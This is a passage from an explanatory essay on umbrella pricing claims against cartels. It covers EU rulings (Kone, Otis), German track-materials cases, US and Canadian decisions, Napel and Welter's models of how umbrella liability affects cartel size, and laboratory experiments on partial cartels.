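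The Court left it to the Austrian courts to decide whether ÖBB met these conditions. It helped the railway that the cartel's members had allocated projects worth at least a third of the Austrian market. Its clearest claims would be for projects that the cartel had allocated but an outsider won, because the members had rigged their bids for those. For a contract that the cartel had never discussed, ÖBB would have to show that the cartel had raised prices across the market, which is harder.

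The ruling also binds national courts outside Austria that face a similar problem (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, 2014).

### Objections to the ruling

Kone and Otis argued in Luxembourg that damages would be punitive because they had earned nothing from the sales in question. The Court replied that liability for causing a loss does not depend on what the wrongdoer gained. In the escalator example, the buyer overpaid by 12 and would receive 12 in damages, leaving it no better off than without the cartel. Likewise, a careless driver who breaks a window has to compensate the owner despite gaining nothing from the damage.

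The reply is sound as a matter of compensation, but it doesn't address whether the total damages would be too high. In the earlier example of a cartel facing a competitive fringe, the cartel's profit rises by only 100, from 800 to 900, while compensating every buyer would cost it 375, mostly for sales it never made. Whether that deters too much depends on how often cartels escape detection.

The manufacturers also warned that umbrella claims would discourage cartel members from applying for leniency, because a confession helps customers to sue. The Court replied that the Commission's leniency notice is not legislation and does not bind member states, so it cannot take away an individual's right to compensation. The Court did not examine whether fewer firms would actually come forward.

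Lawyers' reactions were mixed. *“Umbrella Effects” and Private Antitrust Enforcement* (2014) calls the judgment the Court's most expansive reading of private enforcement to that point. In *When the CJEU opens the umbrella, lawyers and economists get ready* (2014), Sanchez-Graells and Peyer accused the Court of judicial activism; Sanchez-Graells had already criticised Kokott's Opinion. They point out that a claimant who bought from a firm outside the cartel has to show that the cartel inflated the market price and that the higher price harmed the claimant. US courts deal with the same problem as a question of antitrust injury.

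The charge of activism has some basis. Article 101 does not mention damages, and the EU's legislature was completing a directive on competition damages claims when the Court ruled. Legislators could have weighed the cost of extra lawsuits against the benefit of extra deterrence and decided either way, which a court answering one question from one case is badly placed to do. But the Court had recognised a right to damages for "any individual" in *Courage* thirteen years earlier, and the Austrian rule excluded a whole group of individuals regardless of their evidence. Anyone who accepts *Courage* has to justify that exclusion.

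Hoffer (2014), in *Umbrella Pricing*, an Austrian commentary written between the Opinion and the judgment, objects that Kokott assumes a kind of special European civil law while leaving proof of the loss to national law. The judgment is more cautious than the Opinion because it treats causation as a matter for national law within limits. But the result is similar, since EU law requires that umbrella purchasers have a chance to sue and each country decides how they prove their case.

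Other critics doubted that the ruling would achieve much. Chillin'Competition's *Umbrella pricing* (2014) argues in its headline that the principle of effectiveness "may go too far with little effective consequences", and finds Kokott's prediction of a groundbreaking judgment somewhat overstated. This conflicts with the fear of over-deterrence, since claims that almost nobody can prove will deter firms little. Governments had worried that umbrella claims would overwhelm their courts. Kokott responded by pointing to the "high hurdles" of proof that claimants must clear, according to Bristows' *Elevated liability for cartelists* (2014).

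Boyle, Bolster and Bronfentrinker, of Hausfeld, a law firm that acts for claimants, read the ruling as confirming that any person may recover all the loss a cartel causes, including loss on purchases from outsiders. The Court's holding was narrower, because claimants must first satisfy the two conditions about the market. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2014) stressed that claimants still have to prove causation, and the later German cases suggest that this was the better guide.

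### The Damages Directive

The European Parliament voted on the EU's draft Damages Directive on 17 April 2014, seven weeks before the *Kone* judgment. The Directive became law that November, and member states had until 27 December 2016 to implement it. It does not mention umbrella pricing by name, but it gives anyone harmed by an infringement of competition law a right to full compensation, and after *Kone* that includes umbrella purchasers.

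The Directive also deals with part of the worry about leniency. Normally each cartel member is liable for the whole of the harm, so a claimant can sue any of them. A member that has received immunity from fines is still liable to its own direct and indirect customers, but everyone else can claim from it only if they cannot get full compensation from the other members.

If C confesses to a cartel with A and B and receives immunity, a buyer that overpaid an outsider by EUR 100,000 must claim from A or B, and can turn to C only if they cannot pay. If A pays the full sum, it can ask B and C to contribute according to their relative responsibility for the harm. So C can still end up paying part of an umbrella claim, but usually only after A or B has compensated the buyer.

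The Directive's rules on proof help umbrella purchasers less. Courts must presume that a cartel caused harm unless its members prove otherwise, and they may estimate the amount if a claimant has shown harm but cannot reasonably put an exact figure on it. The presumption does not establish who suffered the harm, so a court could presume that a cartel had raised its own prices and still find no evidence that any outsider followed. In 2021 Germany added a presumption that purchases from cartel members were affected if they fell within the cartel's scope, but it does not cover purchases from outsiders.

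### Claimants who bought nothing

The Austrian lift cartel led to another case before the European Court of Justice. The region of Upper Austria had given subsidised loans for housing construction, whose size depended on building costs. The region argued that the cartel had made lifts more expensive and therefore the loans larger, and that the region could have invested the difference at a better return. It had not bought any lifts itself, from the cartel or anyone else.

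Kokott advised the Court in July 2019 that parties not active in the cartel's market should be able to claim damages, though Mishcon de Reya expected them to face significant hurdles in proving causation (*ECJ advised to expand claims against cartelists*, 2019). In December the Court ruled in *Otis* that a body that subsidised buyers in this way may sue. The Austrian court still had to establish whether the region could have made more profitable investments and whether it had proved the causal link (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, 2019).

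*Otis* extends the reasoning of *Kone* to subsidies. In *Kone*, the extra cost reached the claimant through the price charged by a competitor of the cartel, and in *Otis* through a subsidy calculated from the price. Both can happen in a single purchase, when a buyer pays an outsider too much and a public authority funds part of the cost. German judges had to deal with that combination.

### What German courts ask buyers to prove

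Makers and dealers of rails, switches and sleepers in Germany ran a cartel known as the "Schienenfreunde" (friends of rail) from 2001 at the latest until investigators uncovered it in May 2011. They assigned regular customers to each firm. When a customer asked for bids, the chosen firm told the others what to offer, and the others bid too high, too late or not at all, usually in return for subcontracts or other business.

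In *Schienenkartell IV* (2020), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, decided that buyers can recover umbrella losses under German law. The claimant, a public body responsible for Munich's local transport, had made ten purchases of track materials between 2001 and 2008, five from cartel members and five from outsiders. It claimed at least EUR 454,457 in total.

German law sets much the same conditions for liability as Austrian law did. The loss must not lie completely outside the probable course of events, and the broken rule must be one that protects against such a loss. The Bundesgerichtshof held that umbrella losses meet both conditions. It added that a third party's conduct does not in itself break the causal chain, and that cartel members can in principle foresee umbrella effects. Austrian judges thus chose the categorical bar, which general principles of civil law did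 not require.

The appeal court in Munich had accepted the claim for one purchase from an outsider, a 2005 order for rails. The outsider's bid was 1.5% below the lowest cartel bid. The court reasoned that after four years the cartel had probably raised its bids by more than 1.5%, so the competitive price would have been lower than the price Munich paid.

Suppose the cartel member bid 100 and the outsider 98.50. If the cartel had raised its member's price by 5%, the member would have bid about 95.20 without the cartel and won. Munich would then have overpaid by about 3.30, even if the outsider would have bid 98.50 either way. The claimant can therefore show a loss without proving that the outsider changed its price, which is the hardest part of the proof.

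The Munich court also found that the outsider had raised its price. It had bid in tenders across Germany and could see what others were charging, and its bids in Munich had moved closer to the cartel's over time. The cartel's members held a considerable share of the market. Rails are not all identical, but that mattered little because the tender specified exactly what bidders had to supply.

The same court rejected a claim over an order that Munich had placed with an outsider in September 2001, after a January tender. It thought that outsiders could not have recognised the higher price level and adjusted to it so early in the cartel's life. The argument is plausible for a firm that learns from past tenders, but it is a weaker reason to reject the loss altogether. If the members' bids were already inflated, a member might have won the contract at a lower price without the cartel, even if the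 outsider had not noticed the higher prices.

The Bundesgerichtshof set the judgment aside because the Munich judges had relied on prima facie proof, which lets a court infer a fact from the typical course of events, to find that the cartel's own bids were inflated. In December 2018, after the Munich decision, the Bundesgerichtshof had ruled that cartels which share out quotas and customers do not follow a course typical enough for such proof. The finding about the outsider was set aside only because it rested on the finding about the members. The Bundesgerichtshof also saw no sound basis for assuming that the overcharge was at least 1.5%.

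However, if the Munich court again concluded that the cartel had raised its members' bids, its reasoning about the outsider could stand. An umbrella purchaser therefore has to show both that the cartel raised its members' prices and that this raised the outsider's price, and the second claim fails if the first does.

German judges start from the experience that cartel prices are on average higher than competitive ones. In *Kartellschadensersatz* (2021), a case about transport operators in Cologne, Bonn and nearby towns, the Bundesgerichtshof explained that this experience is one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest and does not shift the burden of proof to the defendants.

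On the second argument, the Bundesgerichtshof ruled out prima facie proof because too many factors affect an outsider's price. It considers an umbrella effect more likely the larger the cartel's market share and the longer the cartel lasts. The effect is stronger if outsiders cannot easily expand, prices are transparent and products are interchangeable, and weaker if outsiders compete hard with one another or buyers put pressure on them. These factors largely match the economic models, except that in the models interchangeable products produce a large effect only if something limits how much outsiders can sell.

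A claimant must fully convince the court that the cartel was capable of harming it, and the Bundesgerichtshof accepts that buying the cartelised product from an outsider is enough to show this. For a preliminary judgment that the defendants are liable, the claimant then needs to show only a sufficient probability that harm occurred. To set an amount, the court needs a clearly predominant probability with a secure factual basis, but it can estimate.

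In the Cologne case, the claimants had placed 215 orders between 2001 and 2011. Some of the 2001 orders for rails and sleepers went to Thyssen Schulte, which the appeal court in Düsseldorf treated as outside the cartel for those products. The court found no umbrella effect for these orders but still declared the defendants liable for the whole claim, reasoning that the claimants must have suffered some harm somewhere.

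The Bundesgerichtshof rejected this in April 2021. Each purchase creates a separate claim, so a judgment that covers all of them has to establish liability for each one. The court sent the case back to a different panel of judges and instructed it to apply the conditions for purchases from outsiders. A buyer with hundreds of orders therefore cannot rely on strong evidence about its purchases from the cartel to establish liability for its purchases from outsiders.

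A buyer that has proved an umbrella loss can claim it from any firm that took part in the cartel's basic agreement. In another judgment about track materials, the Bundesgerichtshof (2020) held that these firms are jointly liable for all the harm the agreement caused, including harm that arose because weaker competition affected outsiders' bids. A member is liable even if it never bid for the contract in question.

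Subsidies can reduce the damages a buyer receives. Bavaria had subsidised Munich's transport body, and the appeal court refused to take this into account, but the Bundesgerichtshof disagreed. If a city pays a firm outside the cartel 103 for rails worth 100, and the state covers 60% of the price, the state bears 1.80 of the overcharge and the city 1.20. If the city could recover all 3, the state could still claim 1.80 under *Otis*, and the cartel would pay that amount twice.

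The deduction applies only if the grant depended on the purchase price, and the cartel's members generally have to show that it did. In the Munich case, they had not stated the size of the grants or any link to the price of track materials. The deduction also doesn't apply if the state has assigned its own claim to the buyer and told the cartel so, provided the state could not have passed the loss on. The buyer can then recover the whole 3.

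Neither the Munich judgment nor the Cologne one awarded damages for umbrella losses, because both concerned liability in principle and went back to the appeal courts. The loss on a single order may be modest. If an outsider's price of EUR 1 million includes an umbrella effect of 1.6%, one of Caoui's lower estimates for Texas milk, the buyer has lost about EUR 15,700. If the effect is 27%, as Hüschelrath and Veith found for German cement, the loss is about EUR 212,600. Munich's transport body was claiming EUR 12,126 for its expert's costs alone, so a buyer with one small order and a weak umbrella effect has little reason to go to court.

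## Umbrella claims in North America and the argument about deterrence

A buyer with a small umbrella loss has more reason to sue in the United States than in Germany. Section 4 of the Clayton Act, the statute behind most private antitrust claims, lets anyone injured by a violation recover three times the loss plus legal costs, so a loss of $15,000 could bring $45,000 in damages. But American courts disagree about whether umbrella purchasers have standing, the right to bring a claim. Each federal court of appeals can take its own view until the Supreme Court rules on the issue, which it had not done by October 2023, according to Napel and Welter.

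### Why the Third Circuit refused

In the 1970s a grand jury charged five American companies with fixing the price of consumer bags, the small paper bags that hold pet food, cookies or coffee. Two of them pleaded no contest, juries convicted two more, and a jury acquitted the fifth. Several buyers then sued, including Murray's of Baederwood, a grocery store and delicatessen that bought empty bags for its own brand of ice cream. Murray's claimed that it had bought some of its bags from a competitor of the accused companies, and that the price-fixing had allowed this competitor to charge more.

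The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this claim by two votes to one in *Mid-west Paper Products Company v. Continental Group, Inc* (1979). The majority accepted that a literal reading of the Clayton Act might support Murray's claim. But courts had long refused to let everyone touched by the "ripples" of an antitrust violation sue for treble damages, and the majority thought Murray's was too far from the violation. The accused companies had gained nothing from its purchases, because any extra money went to their competitors, who were presumably free to charge less.

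The majority also doubted that anyone could prove the loss. A competitor's price depends on its costs, its marketing strategy and the demand for its product, so the competitor might have charged the same without the conspiracy. This concern came from *Illinois Brick* (1977), in which the Supreme Court barred most indirect purchasers, who buy a cartel's goods through a middleman, from suing for treble damages. Tracing how much of an overcharge each middleman had passed on would have made trials too complicated, so the Court let the direct purchaser claim the whole overcharge. The Third Circuit thought it would be strange to turn away indirect purchasers, whose money does reach the cartel, and admit umbrella purchasers, who might not have lost anything.

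Finally, the majority feared that umbrella claims would ruin the defendants and leave less competition in the industry. In the earlier example of a cartel that controls half of a market's supply, colluding raises the cartel's profit by 100. Treble damages to its own customers would cost it 450, and umbrella claims would bring the total to 1,125. The risk to a single member is greater, because under American law a member that pays the damages cannot recover a share from the others (Napel and Welter 2021, *Unintended Size Effects of Granting Redress to Victims of Umbrella Pricing*, an early version of their paper).

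These figures leave out the chance that the cartel escapes detection. If it has a 15% chance of having to pay for any given year, treble damages to its own customers cost it about 68 a year on average, which is less than it gains. Umbrella claims raise the average cost to 169. In this example, the cartel would be better off colluding under the Third Circuit's rule unless fines made up the difference.

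### Judge Higginbotham's dissent

Judge A. Leon Higginbotham disagreed with the majority on this point alone, arguing that *Illinois Brick* supported Murray's. The Supreme Court had barred claims by indirect purchasers so that one buyer could sue for the whole overcharge and have a claim worth pursuing. Nobody else could sue for the overcharge on Murray's bags, so refusing it standing would leave that loss uncompensated without giving any other buyer a stronger reason to sue.

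He added that direct purchasers may not want to sue, because they can often pass the overcharge on to their own customers and might lose their supplier if they sue. A buyer from a firm outside the cartel doesn't take that risk, because it sues its supplier's competitors.

Higginbotham considered the loss "foreseeable if not inevitable" when firms with a substantial share of a market fix prices. He also did not think it would be much harder to prove than a direct purchaser's loss, because in both cases the court knows the price the buyer paid and has to estimate what the price would have been without the conspiracy. The main difference, in his view, is that defendants know more about their own pricing than about their competitors'.

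This argument works well when the product is uniform and has a single market price. In German cement, for example, an estimate of the cartel members' price increase would also have applied to outsiders. The argument is weaker for differentiated products and tenders, where outsiders often raise their prices by much less than the cartel does. The claimant then has to prove the outsider's response separately, as in the German cases.

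Higginbotham took the danger of ruinous damages seriously but thought it small. He reasoned that only cartels with a large market share can raise their competitors' prices much, so large awards would fall on large companies, or on large groups of smaller ones, that could survive them. He also gave little weight to the fact that the defendants had not profited from Murray's purchases, since treble damages already exceed what a cartel gains. Thirty-five years later the European Court of Justice took the same view in *Kone*.

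### Claims after 1983

In 1983 the US Supreme Court listed factors for lower courts to use in deciding whether a loss is too remote from an antitrust violation. The case, *Associated General Contractors*, did not involve umbrella pricing. Unions had sued over a boycott of building firms that employed their members, and the Court found their loss too indirect. The factors include the nature and directness of the injury, how speculative the claim is, whether others were harmed more directly, and whether the defendants might have to pay twice for the same loss.

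Lower courts have applied these factors to umbrella claims with varying results, usually depending on the facts, according to *Umbrella liability*, a survey by the law firm Hausfeld. Judge Frank Easterbrook, of the Seventh Circuit in Chicago, favoured the claimants. According to Competition Policy International (2020), he reasoned that *Illinois Brick* did not apply because nobody had passed an overcharge on to the umbrella purchasers. He also expected damages to be easy to calculate, because umbrella purchasers probably paid the same overcharge as the cartel's own customers.

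The same survey reports that the Third and Ninth Circuits both denied standing before 1983 but have since narrowed those decisions, so neither now bars umbrella claims as a matter of law. The Third Circuit narrowed its decision in a case about eggs. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, had ruled narrowly to begin with. In *Petroleum Products* (1982), several states sued oil companies on behalf of citizens who had bought petrol, some of it supplied by companies outside the alleged conspiracy. *Illinois Brick* blocked the citizens' claims because they had bought from retailers, not from any oil company. The court warned that proof of an umbrella effect would be "speculative to some degree", but expressly left open whether direct customers of outsiders could sue.

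A judge in Seattle relied on this distinction in a case about liquid crystal display panels, the screens in televisions, monitors and laptops. Costco, a chain of warehouse stores, said it had paid too much for these products because the panel makers had fixed prices. Its expert, the economist Douglas Bernheim, planned to testify that 5–10% of Costco's losses came from products whose panels might have been made by "minor players" outside the conspiracy. Shortly before the trial, the defendants asked the judge to exclude this part of his testimony.

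In *Costco Wholesale Corp. v. Au Optronics Corp. et al*, Judge Richard Jones of the Western District of Washington refused in September 2014 to exclude Costco's umbrella claim. He thought Costco's biggest hurdle would be showing that the minor players had charged high prices because of the conspiracy, since small firms may charge more simply because they are less efficient. But he did not think excluding the claim would simplify the trial, because the jury had to work out how panel prices affected the price of finished products anyway.

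He made one exception, for panels that a minor player had sold to a company that neither belonged to the conspiracy nor had a control relationship with one of its members. Costco could not claim for those panels, because that company was the more direct victim. Under this rule an umbrella purchaser has standing when no one closer to the loss can be expected to sue for it, which is close to Higginbotham's reasoning.

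Jones acknowledged that the California judge who handled most of the panel lawsuits had rejected a similar claim in 2012 and had found that most recent federal decisions also rejected such claims. The claimants in that case had apparently conceded that *Petroleum Products* defeated their federal umbrella claims. The stakes could be larger than they were for Costco. In a related case, *AT&T Mobility LLC v. AU Optronics Corp*, the claimants' expert made one calculation based on the conspirators' share of the panel market and another that counted every purchase, including those from outsiders.

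A jury found for Costco in October 2014 and awarded it about $37 million, according to Knaub (2015) in *Costco, AU Still Spar After $37M LCD Price-Fixing Award*. If umbrella losses made up 5–10% of that, as the expert expected, they came to between $1.9 million and $3.7 million. The trial court upheld the verdict in March 2016, according to the law firm Orrick in *District Court Upholds Antitrust Jury Verdict Against Non-U.S. Manufacturers of Price-Fixed Components* (2016). Jones limited his order to allowing the claim to go to trial, and it does not bind other courts, so its value to later claimants is in its reasoning.

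### Canada

Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 2019, in *Pioneer Corp. v. Godfrey*, that umbrella purchasers can sue cartel members. The case was a proposed class action over an alleged cartel in optical disc drives, the devices that read CDs and DVDs, and the class included people who had bought drives made by firms outside the alleged cartel. The Canadian Competition Act allows "any person" who has suffered a loss as a result of criminal price-fixing to sue. The majority found that those words didn't exclude umbrella purchasers, and it thought letting them sue would serve the Act's aims of compensating victims and deterring cartels.

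The defendants objected that they would face unlimited liability for prices they had not set. The majority answered that the claims were limited to particular products and a particular period, and that every claimant would have to prove that the cartel caused its loss. Justice Suzanne Côté dissented on this point because she considered the losses too remote and the liability indeterminate.

The Clayton Act also gives a claim to "any person" injured by a violation, so the wording of the statutes does not explain why the Canadian court and the Third Circuit disagreed. One difference is that Canada already allowed indirect purchasers to sue, so letting umbrella purchasers sue there would not give them a right that the cartel's own indirect customers lacked.

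### The argument that umbrella claims deter cartels

Higginbotham expected umbrella claims to deter price-fixing as well as compensate its victims. The European Court of Justice also reasoned, in paragraph 23 of *Kone*, that the right to claim discourages agreements that are often secret. In 1982, Blair and Maurer called it "obvious" that such claims would deter more than claims by direct purchasers alone, if the probability of detection stayed the same.

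The argument works if the cartel's membership is fixed. Suppose the cartel that controls half the supply in the fringe market, where the price without a cartel is 40, has a one-in-five chance of having to pay single damages. If only its own customers can claim, its best price is 44.44 and it expects to gain 71 from colluding. If everyone can claim, its best price falls to 43.16 and its expected gain to 38. Napel and Welter prove that umbrella claims lower the price of any partial cartel in their model and that its members then need more patience to keep to the agreement.

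But the burden of umbrella claims varies with a cartel's share of supply. In the same market, a cartel would owe the following damages for each 1 of extra profit, before allowing for the chance that it avoids paying.

| Cartel's share of supply before it forms | Extra profit from colluding | Damages per 1 of extra profit, own customers only | Damages per 1 of extra profit, all customers |
|---|---|---|---|
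| 25% | 11 | 1.71 | 7.88 |
| 50% | 100 | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| 75% | 400 | 1.33 | 2.22 |
| 100% | 1,280 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

A small cartel raises the price only a little, but many customers of other firms also pay the higher price. Higginbotham was right that the total damages against such a cartel would be small, but they would be large compared with what it gains. A cartel that includes every seller has no umbrella purchasers to compensate, so umbrella claims do not affect its profit.

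Napel and Welter base their challenge to the deterrence argument on this difference. Firms stay out of a large cartel because they can free-ride on a smaller one. If umbrella claims make the smaller cartel unprofitable or force it to cut its price, staying out is less profitable, and a larger cartel that used to lose members can keep them.

### Five firms under two rules

Their main example is the five-firm market described earlier, with demand of 10 − *p* and a capacity of 3 units per firm. The authorities have a one-in-five chance of detecting the cartel in each period. If they do, its members pay a fine of half that period's profit and compensate every customer entitled to claim. The firms are patient enough for a cartel of any size to charge its most profitable price.

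A cartel of *s* members sells whatever the outsiders leave, which is *R* = 10 − *p* − 3(5 − *s*) units. If only its own customers can claim, each member expects to earn

0.7 × *p* × *R* / *s*,

because expected fines take a tenth of the profit and expected damages another fifth. If all customers can claim, each member expects to earn

*p* × [0.9*R* − 0.2(10 − *p*)] / *s*,

because the damages now cover everything sold in the market. Outsiders sell at full capacity and owe nothing under either rule.

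| Members | Price, own customers claim | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | Price, all customers claim | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 1.50 | no profitable cartel | – | – |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.93 | 6.00 | 1.14 | 0.31 | 3.43 |
| 4 | 3.50 | 2.14 | 10.50 | 3.07 | 1.65 | 9.21 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 3.50 | – | 5.00 | 3.50 | – |

If only the cartel's own customers can claim, a cartel of two is stable. A third firm would earn 0.93 by joining but 1.50 by staying out. For the same reason, a member of a cartel of three would leave.

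Umbrella claims make the cartel of two unprofitable at any price. The cartel can sell at most 1 unit, because buyers want only 10 units when the price is close to zero and the three outsiders supply 9 of them. At a price of 0.10, the cartel would earn less than 0.10 and expect to pay almost 0.20 in damages.

If a firm left a cartel of three, the other two would not sustain a cartel, so the price would fall to cost and the firm would earn nothing. It therefore stays, even though it earns only 0.31. A fourth firm earns 3.43 outside the cartel and would earn 1.65 inside, so it stays out. The stable cartel grows from two members to three, and the price rises from 0.50 to 1.14.

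Customers are worse off on average under the wider rule, even though more of them can claim. Under the narrower rule, they buy 9 units from outsiders with no compensation and half a unit from the cartel with a four-in-five chance of no compensation. Their expected uncompensated overpayment is 0.50 × (9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 4.70. Under the wider rule, they buy 8.86 units, all with a four-in-five chance of no compensation, so the figure is 1.14 × 0.8 × 8.86 = 8.08, or 72% more. Their expected compensation rises from 0.05 to about 2, but their total overpayment more than doubles.

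### When prices fall instead

The result depends on the firms' discount factor, which measures how patient they are. Less patient firms are more tempted to cheat, so a cartel may have to charge less than its most profitable price to keep its members from cheating, and small cartels may not hold together at all. Solving Napel and Welter's equations for the same five firms at several discount factors gives these stable cartels.

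| Discount factor | Members and price, own customers claim | Members and price, all customers claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5 members, 1.43 | 5 members, 1.43 |
| 0.65 | 4 members, 1.00 | 5 members, 2.50 |
| 0.72 | 4 members, 2.20 | 4 members, 1.34 |
| 0.80 | 3 members, 1.43 | 4 members, 2.71 |
| 0.90 | 3 members, 2.00 | 3 members, 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 2 members, 0.50 | 3 members, 1.14 |

At discount factors of 0.72 and 0.90, the number of cartel members does not change and the usual view is right. At 0.90, umbrella claims halve the price. But that view holds only in narrow ranges, and if every discount factor between 0 and 1 is equally likely, umbrella claims raise the average overcharge from 0.62 to 1.01. Average consumer welfare, including expected compensation, falls by about 2%. The fall is small partly because no cartel can form under either rule at discount factors below 0.53.

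Napel and Welter list three conditions that must hold for umbrella claims to raise prices by enlarging cartels: some partial cartel must be stable before umbrella purchasers can claim, the claims must not make every cartel unprofitable, and larger cartels must charge higher prices than smaller ones. The first condition probably holds in many markets, given how many detected cartels are partial.

### How much the assumptions matter

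The example assumes that a cartel of three is no easier to detect than a cartel of two. But a third member could leak information, and the higher price could attract attention. In their 2021 version, Napel and Welter calculate that customers' uncompensated overpayment would be the same under both rules if the chance of detection rose from 20% with two members to about 26% with three. Umbrella claims would lower the price only if the chance of detection with three members exceeded 28.6%. Umbrella claims might also increase detection by giving more customers a reason to complain. Napel and Welter point out that this would affect only partial cartels, which would make a cartel of the whole industry relatively more attractive.

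They also leave out the cost of organising a cartel, which matters more here than they suggest. In the two-firm cartel that umbrella claims eliminate, each member earns only 0.09 per period. If meetings and secrecy cost each member 0.10, two firms would not collude even if outsiders' customers had no right to claim. A cartel of three would then be stable under both rules, because a member that left would earn nothing. Umbrella claims would cut the cartel's price from 2.00 to 1.14, so this small change in the assumptions would replace the harmful effect with the one that Blair and Maurer expected.

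Capacity limits make the calculations simple, but Napel and Welter also find the effect without them. In a market of seven firms with differentiated products, umbrella claims again increase the stable cartel from two members to three. The members' price rises from 18.91 to 19.89 and the outsiders' price from 18.24 to 18.55. Expected uncompensated overpayments rise from 136 to 373. This result is even more sensitive to small changes in profit. If only the cartel's own customers can claim, a member of a cartel of three earns 543.12 and would earn 543.29 by leaving. If leaving had any noticeable cost, three members would be stable under both rules, and umbrella claims would lower their price from 20.33 to 19.89.

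The argument is stronger when damages are high. Suppose the five firms face treble damages, as in the United States, and a 21% chance of detection. With umbrella claims, only a cartel of all five firms is profitable, and it charges 5.00. Without umbrella claims, the price would be 0.50, or 2.00 if organising costs ruled out a cartel of two. If the chance of detection were 19%, four firms would collude under umbrella claims and charge only 0.95, so slightly better detection could raise the price fivefold. Above about 29%, no cartel would be profitable with or without umbrella claims.

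The example also assumes that firms can join freely and that a stable cartel will form. A third firm might refuse, or the first two might not trust it. Umbrella claims would then break up the cartel of two, no other cartel would replace it, and the price would fall to cost.

The problem remains even if firms can move together or look further ahead. If several outsiders can join at once, the stable cartel grows from four members to five, and the price rises from 3.50 to 5.00. If firms anticipate how others will react to a departure, cartels of two and four are stable without umbrella claims, and cartels of three and five are stable with them. Unequal firm sizes make partial cartels more likely, and Napel and Welter conclude that this makes their warning more relevant.

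They offer proofs and numerical examples but no data on whether real cartels have grown where umbrella purchasers can sue. They show that wider liability can raise prices, which makes the deterrence argument less obvious than Blair and Maurer thought, but they do not show how often this happens. Their examples with single damages also depend on very small profits.

Napel and Welter do not oppose compensation, but they advise judges and policymakers to justify it by fairness or legal principle instead of deterrence. They also reject making outsiders compensate their own customers, because this would push firms towards joining the cartel by making it less profitable to stay outside, without making the cartel itself less profitable.

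## Experiments with people and with AI agents

The main difficulty in studying real cartels is estimating the competitive price. Laboratory experiments avoid it because the experimenter sets costs and demand and can run the same market with and without a cartel. But experiments on collusion long left no room for firms outside the cartel. Gomez-Martinez (2017) points out in *Partial Cartels and Mergers with Heterogeneous Firms* that many used markets of two firms. Experiments with more firms usually required all of them to agree before a cartel could form, or let all of them take part in the discussion.

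### What people charge as outsiders

Odenkirchen (2020), in *Collusion and Competition in Oligopolistic Markets*, measured an umbrella effect directly in an experiment with 144 participants and four sellers per market. Two sellers could each supply 200 units and two could each supply 50, at no cost. Simulated buyers wanted 300 units at any price up to 100 and bought from the cheapest seller first. In half the markets, the two large sellers could chat before setting prices. The small sellers knew about the chat but could not join it. In the other half, nobody could communicate.

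The market is a simplified version of Bos and Harrington's model. If the sellers compete, the price should fall to zero. If the large sellers hold their price at 100, the small ones should charge 99 and sell all they have. Participants instead sold at these average prices.

| | Large sellers | Small sellers |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 34.35 | 33.59 |
| Large sellers in a cartel | 96.21 | 88.01 |

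The outsiders raised their price by 54, or 88% of the cartel's increase of 62, compared with a quarter in the earlier three-firm example. The share was much higher in this experiment because buyers don't cut back until the price passes 100, and the outsiders can supply only a third of them. If the cartel charged 100, an outsider would earn 1,700 a period by still charging 34 and 4,950 by charging 99.

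The averages cover only sellers who sold something, so they leave out any outsider who asked too much and sold nothing. Odenkirchen also counted a cartel only in periods when the large sellers had chatted and then charged the same price, which they did about 80% of the time. He repeated the comparison using all periods and reached the same conclusions.

The outsiders' prices were about 8 below the cartel's on average, although the gap in theory is 1. In 21 of the 49 markets with cartels, the large sellers always charged 100. Outsiders in those markets took several periods to raise their prices and averaged 90.4. In the other 28 markets, the cartel often undercut the outsiders. If the outsiders charge 99, a cartel that charges 98 sells to all 300 buyers and earns 29,400, but at 100 it sells only 200 units and earns 20,000. Undercutting is more profitable at any price above 66.67, because selling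 300 units at 66.67 also earns 20,000.

Odenkirchen calculates the prices to expect if the cartel acts as one large firm and both sides anticipate this. In that case, each side varies its price unpredictably between 66.67 and 100. His formulas imply that the cartel charges 100 two-thirds of the time and averages 93.7, while outsiders average 81.1. In the 28 markets, cartels charged 100 in 65% of cases and averaged 91.4, while outsiders averaged 83.5.

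The averages fit well, but participants responded to each other's prices instead of choosing at random. The cartel undercut the outsiders, the outsiders cut their prices in turn, and once the outsiders' prices were low enough, the cartel returned to 100. Cartel members could coordinate this by warning each other in the chat. Without it, one member's price cut would have looked like cheating.

If both sides play as the formulas predict, the cartel earns the same 20,000 that it would by always charging 100, but each outsider's expected profit falls from 4,950 to 3,333. A cartel whose members can talk to each other may therefore reduce outsiders' gains without lowering its own profit, and the outsiders' customers pay less.

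### Whether people join

The small sellers in Odenkirchen's markets could not join the cartel, but Gomez-Martinez let 176 participants choose whether to join. In his first design, six firms with capacities of 80, 70, 60, 20, 20 and 20 served 120 buyers, who would pay up to 10. Every five rounds, each participant could pay a small fee to join a chat, where nothing they said was binding.

A cartel of the three large firms is stable. If it charged 10, its members would earn 229, 200 and 171 per round, while each small firm could charge 9 and earn 180. A small firm that joined would earn only about 70. If the firm with 60 units left, the outsiders could serve all 120 buyers, the price would fall to 1, and that firm would earn 27.

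The second design merged the 70-unit firm with a 20-unit one, which left capacities of 90, 80, 60, 20 and 20. The two largest firms could then sustain a cartel alone, but they would earn only 106 and 94, while the 60-unit firm would earn 540 outside it.

Gomez-Martinez ran 32 markets of each kind. Partial cartels appeared in half of them, though he counted any market where, in even a single round, at least two firms charged 10 and made sales while others charged less. The firms in a market never all charged 10 in the same round, and everyone joined the chat on only 11 of 192 occasions. Cartels in the six-firm markets consisted mostly of large firms, which fits Bos and Harrington's prediction.

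In the merged markets, the two largest firms never formed a cartel on their own, although theory allows it. Some cartels included all three large firms, even though the 60-unit firm would have earned about 209 inside the cartel and 540 outside it if the other two had continued without it. Gomez-Martinez suggests that participants considered the two-firm cartel unfair. The temptation to leave still seems to have mattered, because cartels in these markets kept to their agreements for an average of only 4.8 of 15 rounds, compared with 8.9 in the six-firm markets.

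The comparison between the two designs uses the average price across all sellers, so it does not show how closely the outsiders followed the cartel. In markets where the sellers in the chat controlled at least 60% of capacity, the average price was about 30% lower after the merger. The merger left fewer firms but made the cartels less durable.

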